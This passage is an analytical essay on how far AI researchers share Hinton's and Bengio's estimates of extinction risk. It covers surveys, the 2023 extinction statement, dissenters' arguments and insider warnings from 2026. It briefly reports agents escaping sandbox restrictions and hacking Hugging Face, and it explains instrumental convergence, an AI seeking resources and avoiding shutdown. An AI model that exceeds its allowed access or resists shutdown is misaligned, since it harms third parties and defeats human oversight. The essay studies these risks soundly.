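Results from smaller studies vary widely, mostly because their questions covered different things. The median in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey was 2%, which is about what we would expect if AI Impacts' sample were moderately biased toward worried people.

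In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They found that 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, a result that became a headline in Improve the News' *Survey*. "Plausibly" doesn't specify a probability, so a respondent could have agreed while thinking the chance was 1%. Nuclear war might also leave most of humanity alive. The 36% is close to the share of AI Impacts' respondents who gave 10% or more, but the similarity means little because the two surveys asked different questions.

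The forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 is more useful for judging Hinton's numbers, because participants estimated the chance of literal extinction by a set date. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% within 30 years is at least three times the experts' figure and at least 26 times the superforecasters', and it covers a much shorter period. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, and they have since badly underestimated the speed of AI progress, so their lower figure isn't a reason to think Hinton is wrong.

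Researchers may give low estimates because many of them don't know the arguments for high ones. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21% of AI experts in a 2025 study by Severin Field had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Field found that the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Yet 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

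Familiarity and worry may be linked because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because worried people are more likely to read about them. If learning were the main cause, AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the subject should have been far more pessimistic than the rest, but they were only somewhat more pessimistic. Field's result supports the claim that many researchers disagree with Hinton without having studied his reasons, but it doesn't show that they would agree with him if they had.

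Researchers near the front of the field may be more worried than the average author. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. However, the group was small and selected by the interviewers, and none of the 20 had to put a probability on extinction.

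The same caution applies to the November 2026 survey that Sandle reported, in which a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A small bias in who responds can create a majority. If 55% of respondents held this view, for example, but people who held it were 1.5 times as likely to take part, the true share would be 45%. The result suggests that concern may have grown since 2023, but without the sample size and recruitment method, it can't show how many researchers now share that concern.

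## Reading the extinction statement and the public dissent

Besides the surveys, the main evidence that colleagues support Hinton and Bengio is the list of signatures on a statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed at release. Over 100 of them were professors of AI.

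A survey lets everyone in a sample answer yes or no, while a petition records only supporters who hear about it and care to sign. A petition can therefore show that a view has serious supporters, but not what share of the field holds it.

### Who signed

The names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* come in two groups, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". By October 2024 there were about 690. A rough count by job title gives:

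| Kind of signatory | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Professors of AI and related subjects | 165 | Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Barto |
| Other AI scientists, mostly at companies | 145 | Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Ian Goodfellow |
| Executives and people from other fields | 375 | Sam Altman, Bill Gates, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the musician Grimes |

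So more than half the names on the statement are not evidence of what machine-learning researchers think. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted three Turing Award winners, but one of them, Martin Hellman, is a cryptographer.

Whatever the typical researcher thinks, though, Hinton and Bengio are not the only signatories who helped build the field. The others include Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; Goodfellow, who co-wrote the standard one on deep learning with Bengio; Barto, who co-wrote the one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards; and David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo.

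How CAIS gathered the names affected who is on the list. It first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, according to Roose, and the text then reached several of the big AI companies, where employees added their names. The signatures seem to follow those contacts. Nine AI professors at the University of Toronto signed besides Hinton, but only one did at Carnegie Mellon, which has one of the largest AI faculties in the world. Dozens of people at Google DeepMind signed, but only two at Meta, one of them a director of marketing science. Opinion may differ between these places, but probably not by enough to explain these gaps.

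### What a signature is worth

The 2,778 participants in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were 15% of the researchers it could reach, so that population was about 18,500. A hundred professors would be 0.5% of it. All 310 or so AI scientists on the later list would be 1.7%, and their true share is lower because some of them don't publish at the conferences AI Impacts used.

The other 98% do not necessarily disagree. Even if response bias were severe and only 18% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, that would be about 3,300 people, more than ten times the number of AI scientists who signed. Most researchers with estimates like Hinton's therefore did not sign. Some will never have seen the statement, and others may dislike petitions, CAIS or the comparison with nuclear war.

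People could sign the extinction statement without sharing Hinton's estimate of the risk. The statement gives no probability or date, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it doesn't describe the risks either. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could still sign, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, in expected deaths, to the certain loss of 80 million, which most people would call a global priority.

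Some signatories may put the risk below even 1%. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement, then wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and took the sentence to mean that AI belonged among the serious risks. In October 2024 the list still included both him and Yudkowsky, who is at the opposite extreme. Schneier isn't a machine-learning researcher, so his case doesn't show how many AI scientists read the sentence as loosely as he did.

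CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all support it. An open letter two months earlier had been more specific, asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It got more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading AI companies.

Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had previously voiced their fears only in private. If he is right, the list of signatories would show that people had become more willing to speak publicly, but it would be poor evidence that opinion in the field changed in 2023. That reading is compatible with the flat survey medians of 2022 and 2023.

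### What the dissenters argue

LeCun, the third laureate, who led AI research at Meta in 2023, did not sign. He responded on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist. He wrote that nobody had a basic design for a machine as intelligent as a dog, so it was too early to discuss how to make a superhuman one safe. He has also long argued that people who expect AI to seize power are projecting human nature onto machines.

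LeCun's argument about timing was much stronger in 2023 than it is now, and even then it depended on safety research being quick. If making such a system safe takes 20 years and building it takes 10, safety research that waits for a design will start too late. His argument about human nature answers the fear, familiar from films, that robots will resent their makers, but the usual argument for loss of control doesn't depend on an AI having human ambitions. It assumes only instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. LeCun would have to show that engineers can reliably prevent that behavior.

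Yann LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The interview followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restrictions. In one, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents had done what people asked of them, that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents were "totally preventable".

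LeCun's diagnosis of the incidents is reasonable, but less reassuring than he makes it sound. When an agent breaks into another company while doing exactly what it was told, that is close to the problem Russell describes, of machines that carry out requests to the letter. LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If so, they may fail to prevent dangers that competent engineers could. But the failure of a badly built sandbox in 2026 is weak evidence that a well-built one would fail against a smarter system.

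LeCun has not put a number on the risk. Scribner reported him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who gave nuclear holocaust a 10% chance could say this and still put AI doom at 1%. LeCun's disagreement with Hinton is clearly large, but his comparison can't be converted into a probability to compare with Hinton's 10% to 20%.

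Andrew Ng, who co-founded the deep-learning team Google Brain, took a similar position in 2023. In a post that spring, he named pandemics, climate change and asteroids as existential risks. He wanted AI to develop faster because he expected it to help solve all of them. These benefits are real, but they don't make the risk small. A system good enough to design vaccines may also help someone design a virus, which is one of the routes in Bengio's formula. Ng and Hinton discussed their differences in June 2023 and agreed that AI scientists should work toward a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on climate change.

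Ng also argued that large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to obtain regulation that would burden their open-source competitors. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that critics repeated the charge in 2026 and added that the companies hoped to raise their valuations. The charge could explain what chief executives say, but it doesn't explain why professors signed or why anonymous survey respondents gave high probabilities. LeCun doesn't accept the claim about valuations. He told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and he attributes it to delusion and to effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. If he is right that the warnings hurt the industry, they are probably sincere.

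Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. She regards the extinction scenarios as speculative and worries that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hendrycks had addressed this complaint in CAIS's press release, writing that societies must deal with present harms and also anticipate later ones. That principle does not settle whether concern about extinction takes money and attention from other problems, which is an empirical question. The answer may differ between newspapers, governments and research funders.

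In April 2023 Mitchell also examined the popular claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from loss of control, and pointed out that it came from only 162 answers to the 2022 survey. She was right that this was weak evidence. But four times as many people answered the same question in the 2023 survey, and 51% of them gave 10% or more. The number of answers is therefore no longer a good objection, though her doubts about who chooses to respond still apply. The question also covers severe disempowerment, not just extinction.

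Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, who worked with Bengio on the attention mechanism used in today's language models, told VentureBeat in June 2023 that the field glorified "hero scientists" and that talk of extinction was crowding out more concrete issues. His complaint about fame is the hardest of the dissenters' objections to answer. CAIS noted in its press release that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists, but citations measure their influence on computer science, not their skill at forecasting. Bengio has written that AI researchers can't settle the question of extinction risk with the experiments they are used to, and have to reason more as social scientists do. Cho's objection applies equally to LeCun's prize, so it is a reason to ask what a large number of researchers think instead of counting two laureates against one.

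Bengio has also replied to the objection that nobody can estimate the risk. He agrees that nobody can, since people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves and so no statistics to work from. He answers with a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi thought there was a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction and considered it conservative to play this down. Szilard considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution suits a scientist deciding what to publish, while Szilard's is better for deciding what to prepare for. Bengio presumably chose the story because the chain reaction worked, and many 10% possibilities never happen. Still, it shows why being unable to estimate a risk is no reason to estimate it as low. Hinton calls his own figures guesses, so he could agree with LeCun on that point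 and still want precautions.

The four dissenters are as eminent as many of the signatories. Their dissent shows that informed opposition exists but, like the signatures, does not show how common a view is among researchers.

### Bengio's explanation of the disagreement

Bengio asks how colleagues who are "generally rational" and share the same values can disagree so strongly, and he starts with his own case. He read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI and understood the argument, but carried on with his research much as before. He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that AI would bring great benefits long before then, and that designing safety measures for an unknown kind of system was impractical. He says these views are still common among AI researchers. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures, but over a few months in early 2023 it changed his mind.

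He thinks he failed to take the danger seriously earlier for psychological reasons. Researchers want to see their work as good for society and find it painful to consider that it might be greatly destructive, so they are drawn to reassuring arguments. He says he is surely biased too, and he criticises both those who are certain of doom and those who ridicule the fear of it. He thinks the humble course is to give weight to every position that fits the facts, including those one rejects.

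This is a convincing description of Bengio's own change of mind, but it has a problem as an explanation of the field. If researchers had been calm mainly because they thought human-level AI was far off, they should have become more worried when their forecasts for it moved closer in 2023, but the survey medians stayed flat. The wording of the questions explains part of this, though many researchers evidently had other grounds for their low estimates. A motive for believing something is also no evidence that the belief is false. LeCun attributes his opponents' beliefs to their attachment to a movement, and Bengio attributes his opponents' beliefs to their attachment to their work. Both could be right about the psychology without settling anything about AI.

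Bengio's theory also predicts that the people whose careers depend most on advanced AI would be the slowest to express alarm, but in September 2026 some of them were among the most outspoken.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Anthropic's head of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. AI Impacts' published results don't show whether this holds across the field.

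Others followed quickly. 爱范儿's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) counted seven insiders who issued warnings within four days. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who feared that nobody was prepared for the consequences of such rapid progress. Not all of them fully endorsed Coxon's claim. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.

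Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the most prominent rejection that week came from a Pentagon official, who called the warning a doom loop. LeCun's interview with Forlini three weeks later is evidence about researchers' views, but the official's remark is not.

There is good reason to think the warnings were sincere. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and Drake Thomas, who still works there, wrote that he would give up his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe is more doubtful. According to 爱范儿, he thinks many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the danger, which suggests his claim describes Anthropic better than the industry. Employees who disagreed also had little to gain from saying so under a post that millions were reading.

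Several of the people who spoke up had been worried for years. Hubinger signed the 2023 statement, as did Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, whom Semafor describes as a longstanding believer in the danger. Christiano reported becoming more worried because recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hubinger and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, had worked on preventing such outcomes, and people usually choose that work because they already take the danger seriously.

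The better evidence of spreading concern comes from people outside the safety teams. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Hours before he resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Clark said he wasn't sure, and doubting the pace is a much weaker position than seeing a 10% chance of extinction. Still, his is the clearest case of someone outside those teams reporting a change of mind.

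Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and express fear in private, much as Hendrycks had said in 2023. If both are right, public statements have understated the concern inside these companies for at least three years, and some of the apparent sudden change in September was people saying publicly what they already thought. We can infer little from this about university researchers, who gave hardly any of the new warnings.
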